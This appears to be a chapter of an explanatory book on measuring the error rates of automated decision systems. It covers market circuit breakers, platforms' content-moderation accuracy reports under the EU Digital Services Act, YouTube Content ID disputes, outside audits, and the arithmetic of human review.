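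The halts probably made those two days worse, but they did not cause the whole fall. Investors were also worried about a weakening currency and the end of a ban on share sales by large shareholders. Chinese shares continued to fall for much of January after the circuit breaker was removed.

American markets triggered the 7% halt on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, but never reached the 13% limit. An industry working group later concluded that the halts had calmed trading without causing harm. The exchanges that run the halts took part in that study, and nobody can know how far prices would have fallen without the halts. Still, the comparison suggests that the spacing of the limits matters a lot.

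The magnet effect depends on people seeing a halt coming and changing their behaviour. Knight's router would have sent the same orders whether or not a limit was near. China's experience is therefore a reason to design market-wide halts carefully, but hardly an argument against automatically cutting off a single faulty program.

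## Judging the accuracy of automated content moderation

Social media platforms cannot slow down the software that checks posts the way a broker can cap how many orders its software sends each minute, because people upload too much. YouTube alone receives more than 500 hours of video a minute, according to Google's *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). At that volume, even a low error rate produces many mistakes. European law now makes the largest platforms publish accuracy figures, but the platforms have used the same names for very different measurements.

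### From upload to penalty

The simplest check compares an upload with material the platform has already banned. Software reduces each banned image or video to a short code, called a hash or fingerprint, and stores it. The software then hashes every new upload and acts if the result matches a stored hash. Some hashes match only identical files, while others also match resized or cropped copies. YouTube uses hashes to remove known child sexual abuse videos automatically, and its copyright system also relies on matching.

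Matching software repeats any mistake in its bank of images to remove. If someone adds a harmless image, the software removes every copy. It also leaves up copies of any harmful image that nobody has added. The Oversight Board, a panel of outside experts that reviews decisions by Facebook and Instagram's owner, Meta, describes such an omission in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*. Meta had banked a fake nude image of an American public figure after seeing media reports. A similar image of an Indian public figure had received no such coverage, and Meta did not bank it until the Board asked.

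New material has no fingerprint to match, so a classifier, a model trained on posts that people have already judged, scores how likely a post is to break a particular rule. Platforms can set two thresholds on this score. For example, the software might remove posts that score above 0.95, send those between 0.70 and 0.95 to a reviewer and leave the rest up. Raising the upper threshold reduces wrong removals but gives reviewers more work. Raising the lower one reduces their work but leaves more violations up.

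One of the Oversight Board's first cases shows what the middle band is for. A classifier trained to find nudity removed an Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer, although Meta's rules allow nudity for medical purposes and the image had "Breast Cancer" written at the top in Portuguese. Meta then improved how its software accounts for text in images, which made it better at identifying posts that it could not settle and a person should review. During 30 days in early 2023, the software sent reviewers 2,500 posts that it would have removed without the change.

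A removal can also bring a strike against the account, and repeated strikes can lead to limits on posting or to suspension. Wrong strikes can cluster on one account because a classifier can repeat the same mistake on similar posts, such as a charity's weekly posts about breast cancer. If one removal in ten were wrong and the errors were independent, three wrong strikes in a row would happen once in 1,000 times, but for such a charity the chance could be higher. The Board warns that automated violations can accumulate quickly enough to disable an account. Meta now lets users erase a first, less serious strike by completing a short course on the rules. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), this removed more than two million strikes, and nearly half of the users who answered a survey question had not known the rule they broke.

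### When reviewers went home in 2020

Platforms can send uncertain posts to human reviewers only when reviewers are available. In March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, platforms sent most of their reviewers home, where many could not work on sensitive material. YouTube let its software remove more videos without review and accepted that more of the removals would be wrong. It generally did not issue strikes for those removals unless it was highly confident that the video broke the rules.

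| YouTube, 2020 | January to March | April to June |
|---|---|---|
| **Videos removed** | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| **Removals appealed** | About 166,000 | About 325,000 |
| **Videos reinstated on appeal** | About 41,000 | About 160,000 |
| **Reinstated per 1,000 removed** | 7 | 14 |

YouTube users appealed against just under 3% of removals in both quarters, while the share of appeals that succeeded rose from one in four to about half. Precision almost certainly fell, but the size of the fall cannot be calculated from these figures because the other 97% of removals were not appealed. YouTube began returning more decisions to human reviewers that September.

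Facebook made the opposite error. It relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and self-harm, so with fewer reviewers that spring, it acted on fewer of those posts. A platform that loses its reviewers has to replace its two thresholds with one, and wherever it sets that threshold, it will make more mistakes of one kind or the other.

The digital rights group EFF warned in 2020 that measures adopted in a crisis often outlast it, and argues that automated moderation has since become permanent.

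### Meta raises its thresholds

On January 7, 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content", according to Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. For less serious violations, Meta would wait for someone to report a post before acting.

Meta concluded that it was removing too much content. In December 2024 it took down millions of posts a day, and it estimated that one or two in every ten of those removals might have been mistakes, not counting its action against large-scale spam. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) describes how the company then raised thresholds, switched off the automated systems that made the most mistakes while it worked on them, and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal.

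By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved the number of mistakes it made in the United States, and by its next report it had cut them by more than 75%. A company can reduce its number of mistakes partly by removing less. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 15% of them wrongly, and after a change removes 370, 10% of them wrongly. Its mistakes have fallen by 75%, from 150 to 37, but its precision (the share of removals that are correct) has risen only from 85% to 90%. Meta did report acting on less content across a range of policy areas.

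Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide figures for precision, the share of removals that were correct. Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By mid-2026 the figures were about 91% and 92%, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Meta also expresses the same errors as a share of everything people posted, which gives a much lower error rate of less than 0.1%. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so even a rate that low could mean hundreds of millions of wrong removals.

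Meta tracks what it misses by estimating prevalence, the share of views that go to violating posts. Its reports generally describe prevalence as steady, with a few exceptions. Reading the reports together gives a different picture of one exception, violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Period | Share of Facebook views that were of violating violent content | Main reasons Meta gave for the change |
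|---|---|---|
| **Late 2024** | 0.06–0.07% | |
| **Early 2025** | About 0.09% | More people sharing it, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| **July to September 2025** | 0.19–0.20% | Better reviewer training, which changed how staff labelled samples |
| **October to December 2025** | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| **April to June 2026** | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

The share roughly tripled in a year and a half. Meta attributed an increase in spring 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes, an expected trade-off of a higher threshold. But staff labelled the later samples differently, so the table does not show how much of the rise came from the new thresholds. It also does not show whether the change was bad, which depends on how much harm a wrong removal does compared with a violent post that stays up.

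Quarterly figures can also hide short failures. In late 2025 a bug more than doubled the number of wrong removals for what Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) calls a very brief period. A normal quarterly average is little help to a user whose account received strikes during that period.

### Language models replace reviewers

Meta has trained large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to apply its written rules to posts. One of their first uses, in early 2025, was to take posts out of the reviewers' queue when the model was highly confident that they were harmless. If the model is wrong about such a post, the result is a missed action that a reviewer might have prevented.

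Meta said in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) that it would give AI the main role in enforcement wherever the models consistently beat its existing methods in tests. In an early test on sexual solicitation, the software caught more than twice as many violations as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. People would still write the rules and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

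AI was already doing half of Meta's content review in June, according to Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026). *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that the company wants AI to take over more than 90% of the work for some types of content by the end of the year.

Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the company's push to moderate content with AI had resulted in "a mess". They complained that the models miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts they should leave alone, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*. The Guardian also reported that some review teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff, in a passage quoted by Heer (2026) in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*.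 Meta answered that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more violations.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose people make mistakes at the same rate in every language. If AI makes 20% fewer mistakes than people do in the languages used for 90% of posts, and 50% more in the rest, it makes 13% fewer overall. The employees' evidence is anecdotal, but it concerns the cases that an average would not show. Separate results for each language would do much to settle the question.

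### What European law makes platforms publish

The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes two sources of information that the EU's Digital Services Act provides. Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must publish a report every six months that includes the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. When platforms remove or restrict a user's post, they must also send the user a "statement of reasons" and submit a version without personal data to a public database that the Commission has run since September 2023.

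A database record lists the rule the post broke, whether software found the post, and whether software made the decision, but it does not contain the post itself. Researchers can therefore count decisions but cannot judge whether any of them was right, so they depend on the platforms' reports for error rates.

Each platform used to choose its own format for these reports. A common template has applied since July 2025, and the first reports to use it appeared in February 2026. The template uses the same categories as the database so that people can check one against the other, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

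*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) carries out that check for the eight largest social media platforms. It compares all 630 million statements of reasons that the platforms submitted in the second half of 2025 with the reports for the same period. It also gathers the accuracy, precision and recall that each platform reported for its own software.

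### How 99% accuracy can go with 0.15% recall

For videos and other user content, YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.9892, a precision of 0.8635 and a recall of 0.0015. Taken literally, these figures mean its software was right about 99% of the time but caught only about 1 in 670 violations.

These figures are compatible if violations are rare. Let v be the share of items that break the rules. Missed violations make up v × (1 − recall) of all items. Correct removals make up v × recall, and each of them comes with (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. The missed violations and wrong removals together are all the errors, or 1 − accuracy. Solving for v gives:

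v = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

For YouTube this is 0.0108 / 0.9987, or about 1.1%. Ten million items would divide up like this:

| | Software acted | Software did not act |
|---|---|---|
| **Item broke the rules** | 162 | 107,974 |
| **Item was acceptable** | 26 | 9,891,838 |

As in the bank example, accuracy is almost no guide to whether the software works. A program that never acted would be correct on 9,891,864 of the ten million items, an accuracy that also rounds to 0.9892.

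YouTube probably misses less than the reported figure implies, since Google says that automated systems first detect the vast majority of the content it reviews and acts on. YouTube may have counted only the cases in which software acted alone, so that every violation confirmed by a reviewer counted as missed. It also gave ranges where the template asked for averages, which makes the exact values less certain. Readers cannot interpret the figure without knowing how YouTube defines a correct automatic decision.

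### What the figures reveal about the test samples

The same formula works for the other platforms, and the results suggest that they did not test their software on similar material. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three, assuming that all three describe the same set of items.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of items that broke the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
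| **Facebook** | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 | About 1% or less |
| **Instagram** | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.73 | Under 2% |
| **YouTube** | 0.989 | 0.864 | 0.0015 | 1.1% |
| **LinkedIn** | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.87 | Roughly 7% |
| **YouTube advertisements** | 0.977 | 0.963 | 0.9996 | 59% |
| **Pinterest** | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | Roughly three-quarters |
| **X** | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.987 | 75% |
| **TikTok** | 0.918 | 0.976 | 0.938 | 96% |
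| **Snapchat** | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.95 | No possible value |

Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.00, rounded to two decimal places, while missing nearly half of all violations. Its recall can't be meaningfully compared with TikTok's higher figure if TikTok's results come from a collection in which 96% of items broke the rules. A program that deleted everything in such a collection would have an accuracy of 0.96, higher than that of TikTok's software. Ordinary uploads contain far fewer violations. TikTok removed only about 0.5% of the videos uploaded worldwide in the last quarter of 2025, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*.

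TikTok said that automated systems had acted on 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that 97.6% of those decisions proved correct, Social Media Today reports. The template lists these figures as recall and precision. But TikTok can count only the violating content it has found, so the 93.8% figure shows how the work was divided between software and people and leaves out any video that both missed. The regulator's 2023 description of the motorway radar tests raised the same doubt.

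TikTok's accuracy also appears to have dropped sharply from 99.2%, the figure TikTok (2025) reported for the first half of 2025. The drop is weak evidence that the software got worse, because the new report used the new template and its total of removals included comments for the first time, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*.

Snapchat's figures for accuracy, precision and recall cannot all describe the same set of items. With a recall of 0.95 and a precision of 0.94, accuracy would be at least about 0.89, even if every item broke the rules. Averaging results from different countries could produce this mismatch. Snapchat's owner, Snap, replaced its original report with the *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) on April 1, 2026, so anyone using Snapchat's figures should check which version they come from.

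### Who labelled the sample, and how they drew it

An accuracy figure measures how often the software's decisions match somebody's opinion of the right answer. Meta measures precision by sampling posts it has acted on and having people label each one again (*Precision*, 2025). Sometimes two people label the same post, and if they disagree, a third decides. This is a sensible way to measure wrong removals, but it doesn't measure violations the software missed.

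To measure recall, a platform has to look for violations among the posts it left up, which takes a lot of work when violations are rare. If 1 post in 1,000 breaks the rules, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 10 violations. Software that caught 7 of those 10 could have a true recall anywhere between about 35% and 93%. Estimating recall to within 5 percentage points would take about 320 violations, or about 320,000 labelled posts. A platform can reduce the work by labelling a larger share of the posts the software scored highly and correcting for the uneven sampling, but it still has to sample low-scoring posts, because the worst misses are among them.

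YouTube instead samples views and has reviewers judge the videos. In the second quarter of 2025, they found that 0.14% to 0.15% of views were of videos that broke the rules, excluding spam. This rate measures what viewers are exposed to, which is arguably closer to the harm. But violations that few people watch hardly affect it, so a low rate does not prove that the software finds most violations.

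Changes in labeling can change the measured prevalence of prohibited content even when the posts stay the same. When Meta improved its reviewers' training in 2025, its estimate for nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.09–0.11%. In March 2026 the company announced that it would also use AI to help measure prevalence in its next reports. In the next report, Meta credited language models with reducing nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. The models may well have done so, but Meta was also due to change its method of measurement at the same time. If similar models both moderate the posts and label the test sample, they may misread the same posts in the same way, and the error will not show up in the results. Labels from people who did not see the model's answer would guard against this common-cause failure between a system and its test.

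### The missing breakdown by language

The law requires the largest platforms to report accuracy for each official EU language. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24, while LinkedIn covered 22 and X covered 7. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

In the first half of 2025, Google had people judge a random sample of all user contributions to Google Maps, such as reviews and photos, and compared their judgements with the software's decisions. Overall accuracy was 88%, but the breakdown by language showed a range from 72% in Maltese and 76% in Irish to 94% in Greek and Norwegian. Google listed no Maps reviewers for Maltese or Irish, but it also listed none for Bulgarian, where accuracy was 88%. The overall figure is lower than most in the social media reports, but it is more useful because Google explained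 where the sample came from and gave a margin of error.

Automated moderation may be less accurate in non-EU languages. EFF reports that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time, citing internal documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. It is unclear what the 77% is a share of. It most likely means that 77% of the Arabic posts the software deleted were nonviolent, a precision of 23%, because deleting 77% of all nonviolent Arabic posts would have removed most Arabic content from the platform.

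### Reports that contradict the database

For several platforms, the reports and the database differ widely on how many times the platform acted on its own initiative against posts that broke its terms, though the two counts should agree.

| Platform | Actions in its report | Actions in the database |
|---|---|---|
| **TikTok** | 258.7 million | 169.2 million |
| **Facebook** | 171.8 million | 183.9 million |
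| **YouTube, excluding advertisements** | 30.0 million | 0.17 million |
| **X** | 20.9 million | None |
| **Snapchat** | 19.8 million | 0.69 million |
| **LinkedIn** | 4.0 million | 0.15 million |

The two sources also differ on whether people or software made the decisions. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but did not mark any database records as fully automated. Pinterest reported that software alone made most of its decisions, but 99% of its database records list the decision as only partly automated. X marked nearly all its records as manual, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because it usually acted on the day the post appeared. Estimates from the database of how much moderation happens without human review would therefore be badly wrong for these platforms.

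The platforms explain some of the gaps. Snapchat says it used countries as a substitute for languages because it does not generally track the language of posts and some content has no identifiable language. LinkedIn says its interface supports only 15 EU languages. LinkedIn and Pinterest also say that when a post breaks both the law and their own rules, they record only the breach of their rules.

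These explanations are reasonable, and the researchers agree that the Commission should define terms such as "partially automated" more precisely. But unclear definitions do not explain why X submitted almost no records for the first 56 days of the period, or why half of its later records arrived more than a month after the decision. Trujillo and colleagues suspect that separate teams prepare the two sets of data. They recommend using software to check every report against the template's rules before publication. If those rules included simple arithmetic, the check would have flagged Snapchat's impossible accuracy figure.

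## Using appeals and outside audits to find errors

Platforms calculate their accuracy from samples they label themselves. Appeals are a second source of evidence, because they come from people who think the system was wrong about them. But most people never appeal, and whoever decides an appeal may have an interest in the result. YouTube's copyright system is useful for studying both problems because the company publishes figures for each stage of a challenge.

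### How Content ID makes a claim

Content ID checks YouTube uploads for copyrighted music and video. Film studios, record labels and other large copyright owners supply copies of their works, called reference files. YouTube explains in its copyright transparency report that the software compares each upload with fingerprints of these files. It queues some uncertain matches for a person to check, but automated detection produced over 99% of claims in the second half of 2023.

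The copyright owner decides in advance whether a Content ID match will block the video, run advertisements on it and pay the owner, or leave it up and report its viewing figures to the owner. The choice can differ by country. Owners choose advertisements for over 90% of claims, so a wrong claim usually costs the uploader money and leaves the video online. However, any active claim blocks a vertical video that is between one and three minutes long, according to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*.

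A fingerprint can show that two recordings match, but not who owns the recording or whether the law allows someone else to use it. *Great Disappearance Acts Generative Search and Shadow Banning* (2026) argues that wrong claims are probably more common than the reported figures suggest, because such filters cannot properly account for exceptions to copyright.

### How an uploader challenges a claim

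An uploader who objects to a claim files a dispute, which goes to the claimant. YouTube does not mediate. The claimant has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim; otherwise, it lapses.

If the claimant reinstates the claim, the uploader can appeal. The claimant then has seven days to either release the claim or file a legal request for YouTube to remove the video. If the request succeeds, the uploader's channel gets a copyright strike. The uploader can respond with a counter notification, which is a legal request to restore the video. If YouTube accepts the counter notification, it restores the video unless the claimant shows within 10 business days that it has gone to court.

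The 2025 figures below come from TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, and the earlier ones from YouTube's own report.

| | July to December 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Claims** | 1.02 billion | 2.50 billion |
| **Share of claims disputed** | 0.41% | 0.51% |
| **Disputes that ended for the uploader** | 66% | 67% |
| **Appeals that ended for the uploader** | 54% | 75% |

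Few uploaders appeal when a claimant rejects their dispute. In the second half of 2023, claimants rejected 1.4 million disputes, and uploaders appealed 6% of those rejections.

### From overturned claims to an error rate

In 2025, uploaders won 67.42% of 12.8 million disputes, so claimants gave up about 8.7 million claims, or 0.35% of all claims. This would be the error rate only if uploaders had disputed and overturned every wrong claim and had not overturned any valid ones.

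Let s be the overturned share of all claims, here 0.35%. Let c be the share of overturned claims that were really wrong, and d the share of all wrong claims that uploaders manage to overturn. Then:

Error rate = s × c / d

Nobody has published c or d for Content ID. The table shows how much the answer depends on them.

| Share of wrong claims that uploaders overturn | Error rate if every overturned claim was wrong | Error rate if half were wrong |
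|---|---|---|
| **All** | 0.35% | 0.17% |
| **1 in 2** | 0.7% | 0.35% |
| **1 in 10** | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| **1 in 100** | 35% | 17% |

If only one in ten uploaders who receive a wrong claim disputes it and wins, 3.5% of claims are wrong, or about 87 million a year. A system can therefore have a low dispute rate whether it is accurate or very poor. Most decisions that nobody appeals can be wrong, as were most of the fraud findings that Michigan made by computer alone.

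### Why a lapsed claim is not proof of error

YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* (2021) explains that a dispute counts as resolved for the uploader if the claimant releases the claim or lets it lapse. The published total combines releases and lapses. A record label that earns a few cents from a video has little reason to pay someone to read the dispute, so it may let a valid claim lapse, or it may release one to avoid an argument with a fan.

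A reinstated claim doesn't prove that the uploader was wrong, because the claimant judges its own claim. Claimants often back down when keeping the claim would require a legal removal request, which may be one reason so many appeals succeed.

A wrong decision can survive every appeal and be counted as correct. According to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026), a company called Media Nov Records told YouTube in October 2026 that it owned Samantha Shokin's recording of a Bulgarian folk song. YouTube took the video down, put a strike on Shokin's channel and rejected both her appeals. Media Nov dropped the claim within minutes of an email from a 404 Media reporter. The company had used a removal request, which is separate from Content ID, but anyone counting successful appeals would have recorded the request as justified.

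### What else changes a dispute rate

YouTube warns uploaders that if they dispute a claim without a valid reason, the claimant may ask for the video's removal and the channel may get a strike. Someone who earns nothing from advertisements has little reason to take that risk. An uploader can also mute the song or cut out the segment, which ends the claim without a dispute even if the claim was wrong. EFF adds that users can't protest by leaving, because YouTube has no practical rival.

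How often people dispute a decision depends partly on how much they have to lose. In the second half of 2023, uploaders sent counter notifications against 7.5% of removals requested through YouTube's public web form, about 18 times the dispute rate for Content ID. A removal takes the video down and brings a strike, so the uploader has more reason to fight it. But the removal requests were probably also less reliable than Content ID claims, since anyone can use the form and YouTube's staff rejected 6% of requests as likely false claims of ownership. We can't tell from the two rates alone how much each explanation contributes.

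The same difficulty arises with claims that copyright owners make by hand. Uploaders disputed 0.97% of manual claims and 0.42% of automated ones. YouTube credits the difference to years of tuning its automatic detection. That may be right, but owners make manual claims on videos that the software missed, including ones that use a work only briefly, and people are more likely to disagree about those.

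Success rates also depend on the procedure. YouTube passed only 21% of those counter notifications on to the claimant. It rejected most of the others because they lacked legally required details, such as the sender's address, or did not explain the sender's right to use the material. An appeal from someone with a good case therefore counts as a failure if the form is incomplete.

Uploaders can't dispute a claim that Content ID failed to make, so disputes don't show what the system missed. Manual claims give some idea of these misses. Copyright owners made 3.7 million manual claims in the second half of 2023, but that number excludes the misses they did not notice.

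### Appeals under European law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives users the right to challenge a platform's decision to remove a post, limit its reach or suspend an account. Users first complain to the platform. The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that users had appealed 165 million decisions this way and that platforms had reversed 30% of them.

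Users can also go to an independent dispute body. In the first half of 2025, such bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

| Who decides the challenge | Challenges | Share decided for the user |
|---|---|---|
| **The copyright claimant (Content ID disputes, 2025)** | 12.8 million | 67% |
| **The platform (EU appeals, first two years)** | 165 million | 30% |
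| **An outside body (EU disputes, first half of 2025)** | Over 1,800 | 52% of closed cases |

The outside bodies saw a tiny and unusual group of cases, brought by people who were determined enough to pursue them and may have had stronger cases than most. These cases therefore don't establish that platforms judge themselves more leniently than outsiders do. The 52% is good evidence that platforms' decisions include a substantial number of mistakes, but it cannot be applied to the decisions nobody took to an outside body.

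The number of complaints also depends on how the complaint form is designed. On November 30, 2026, the Commission made binding Meta's commitments to simplify reporting and appeals in the EU, and Meta has four months to carry them out. Users will be able to reach the tool for reporting illegal content in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). If complaints rise next spring, the easier form will be the first explanation to consider.

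### Suspensions that outsiders could not examine

Appeals Centre Europe is an outside dispute body with a team of reviewers in Dublin. It began with a grant from the trust that runs Meta's Oversight Board, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *What we can learn from the first Digital Services Act*. Platforms do not have to follow the Centre's decisions.

Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Where reviewers could see the content, they overturned about three-quarters of the platforms' decisions.

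Reviewers at Appeals Centre Europe often could not see the content in dispute. The centre's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, says that platforms were "unable or unwilling" to provide it in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts. The centre's head, Thomas Hughes, told Courthouse News that platforms often blame "operational limitations". If a platform fails to supply the content in an eligible case, the centre makes a default decision in the user's favour.

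Default decisions, which go to the user when the platform does not supply the content, can outnumber decisions based on a review. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* counts more than 7,000 defaults at the centre and 3,000 decisions in which the centre reviewed the content. Users won 59% of the reviewed cases, and would have a success rate of about 88% if defaults were included. The 59% figure should be used as evidence of mistakes, because a default shows only that the platform did not supply the content. The default rule still makes sense as protection for users, since otherwise a platform could win by withholding the evidence.

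Outside review is therefore weakest for suspensions, one of the most severe penalties a platform can impose. The centre could do even less about YouTube at first. Dawn reported that the centre received no content from the company in the period to August 2025 and decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes.

Different bodies also reach different results. User Rights, another dispute body, found the platform's original decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases, according to the DSA Observatory. The difference could reflect stricter reviewers, different platforms or different types of complaint.

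One advantage of the European system is that people can also challenge a platform's refusal to act. Appeals Centre Europe reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them, according to Euronews (2026). These are missed actions, which an appeals system open only to people whose posts were removed would never reveal. The reviewed decisions are a selected group, so the 70% does not mean that platforms get 70% of such reports wrong.

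### Testing with cases whose answer is known

An audit can avoid this selection problem because the auditor chooses the cases instead of relying on complaints. The auditor submits some cases that should trigger the system and others that should not, then counts the errors in each group.

An outside audit can be simple. After YouTube's Content ID flagged one of his educational videos, the German music professor Ulrich Kaiser uploaded copyright-free recordings of Beethoven, Wagner and other long-dead composers. TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* reports that he received copyright claims anyway. His test proved that Content ID could wrongly flag such recordings, but it was too small and specialised to show how often this happened.

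*Understanding the Detection of View Fraud in Video Content Portals* (2015) tested the software that video sites use to exclude fake views from their counts. The study measured both missed actions, where a site counted a fake view, and needless ones, where it excluded a real view. The researchers generated fake views with a program and recruited real people to watch test videos, then checked the sites' own statistics. Because they knew where every view came from, they could identify errors without relying on anyone's judgment.

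The researchers also had to decide when to measure, because YouTube counted more of the fake views in the first few days before settling at a lower rate. They calculated the error rate for each day and took the median, so that the early days would not distort the result. Auditors of other systems that correct themselves later face the same choice, and should report the early errors separately if those can already do harm.

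Copyright is harder to test because the right answer depends on ownership and can vary by country. For *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode. They found that Content ID's rates of over-enforcement (flagging videos it should have left alone) and under-enforcement (missing videos it should have flagged) were both 45%. It also failed to allow for regional differences in copyright protection.

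The researchers consider the matching technology advanced and blame the wrong claims on copyright trolls, who use weak or false claims to make money. Content ID protected major labels' music better than independent labels' music, and the researchers attribute this mainly to YouTube's rules on who may use the system. More precise fingerprints would do little about either problem. This finding is more useful than a dispute rate because it shows what YouTube would have to change.

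The 45% is compatible with the much lower figures from disputes because their denominators differ. Bechtold and colleagues' rate most naturally means the share of test videos Content ID should have left alone that it flagged, while the 0.35% is a share of all claims. The test videos were also chosen to probe copyright enforcement, and many ordinary uploads contain nothing that resembles a reference file. If material as difficult as the test videos appeared in 2% of the uploads that should be left alone, and Content ID never flagged the other 98%, it would wrongly flag 45% of 2%, or 0.9%, of acceptable uploads.

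Researchers can also follow a fixed group of real cases. *This Video is Unavailable* tracked 1,839 music parodies that were on YouTube in January 2012. This method includes removals that nobody contested. But someone still has to judge whether each parody was lawful, and an uploader may have deleted a missing video for personal reasons.

### A procedure for finding and correcting errors

Unlike outside auditors, an operator can draw a random sample from all its decisions. Suppose YouTube took 2,000 undisputed claims at random and independent reviewers found that 60 were wrong. That is 3%, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.75 percentage points. Adding the 0.35% of claims that uploaders got overturned, and assuming those were wrong too, gives a total of about 3.3%. YouTube would then know that uploaders catch about a tenth of the wrong claims, which it cannot work out from the 12.8 million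 disputes alone.

The sample should include occasions when the system did nothing as well as occasions when it acted. Reviewers should see both kinds mixed together, without the system's decision, so that they cannot simply agree with it. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly reject 2% of valid claims, a perfectly accurate system will appear to have an error rate of 2%. Auditors can measure and correct for this by including some cases with known answers.

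The people affected also need prompt notice. YouTube e-mails the uploader, identifies the claimant and shows which part of the video matched. It checks for matches during the upload, so the uploader can cut the material or dispute the claim before publishing, when a mistake has done little harm.

Operators should correct errors fastest where the automated action does the most damage. In September 2022, YouTube cut the time claimants have to answer an appeal from 30 days to 7 and let eligible uploaders whose videos are blocked skip the dispute stage. A blocked video can now return within about a week if the claimant does not respond. When a user wins a case, the operator should also record why. The user should get a remedy after a claimant's admission of error, a missed deadline or a platform's failure to supply evidence, but only the admission should count in an estimate of the system's accuracy.

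The last step is to find the cause of the error and correct it for everyone else affected. One bad reference file can produce thousands of wrong claims. In one case, a news channel submitted public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and YouTube's Content ID made claims against other channels that used it, including NASA's. YouTube's staff look for such files with automated tools and manual review. When they remove one, Content ID releases every claim that came from it, including those the uploaders never disputed.

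## Deciding whether a human reviewer would help

Audits and appeals find errors after they have taken effect. To prevent errors, organisations often have a person check the system's decisions first, overlooking the risk that the reviewer will overturn correct decisions.

### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose a system gets a share e of its decisions wrong. A reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong decisions and mistakenly reverses a share r of the right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if:

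e × c > (1 − e) × r

The table shows 1,000 decisions and a reviewer who corrects 60% of the wrong ones and reverses 4% of the right ones.

| System's error rate | Wrong before review | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions reversed | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |
| **5%** | 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| **1%** | 10 | 6 | 40 | 44 |

This reviewer breaks even when the system's error rate is r / (c + r), or 6.25%. Below that rate, review adds more errors than it removes. A reviewer who helps when a system is new may therefore do harm once its developers have improved it, even if the reviewer is as careful as before.

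The two kinds of error may also do different amounts of harm. Suppose the system imposes 1,000 penalties, 5% of them wrongly, and a wrong penalty does 10 times as much harm as dropping a justified one. Review then lowers the total harm from 500 units to 238, although the number of errors rises from 50 to 58. Now suppose the system takes emergency actions, and cancelling a necessary one does 10 times as much harm as allowing a needless one. The same reviewer then raises the total harm from 50 units to 400.

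### How often people catch a machine's mistakes

Experiments suggest that c can be low even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, gives the figures from the radiology experiment that the EDPS cites. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

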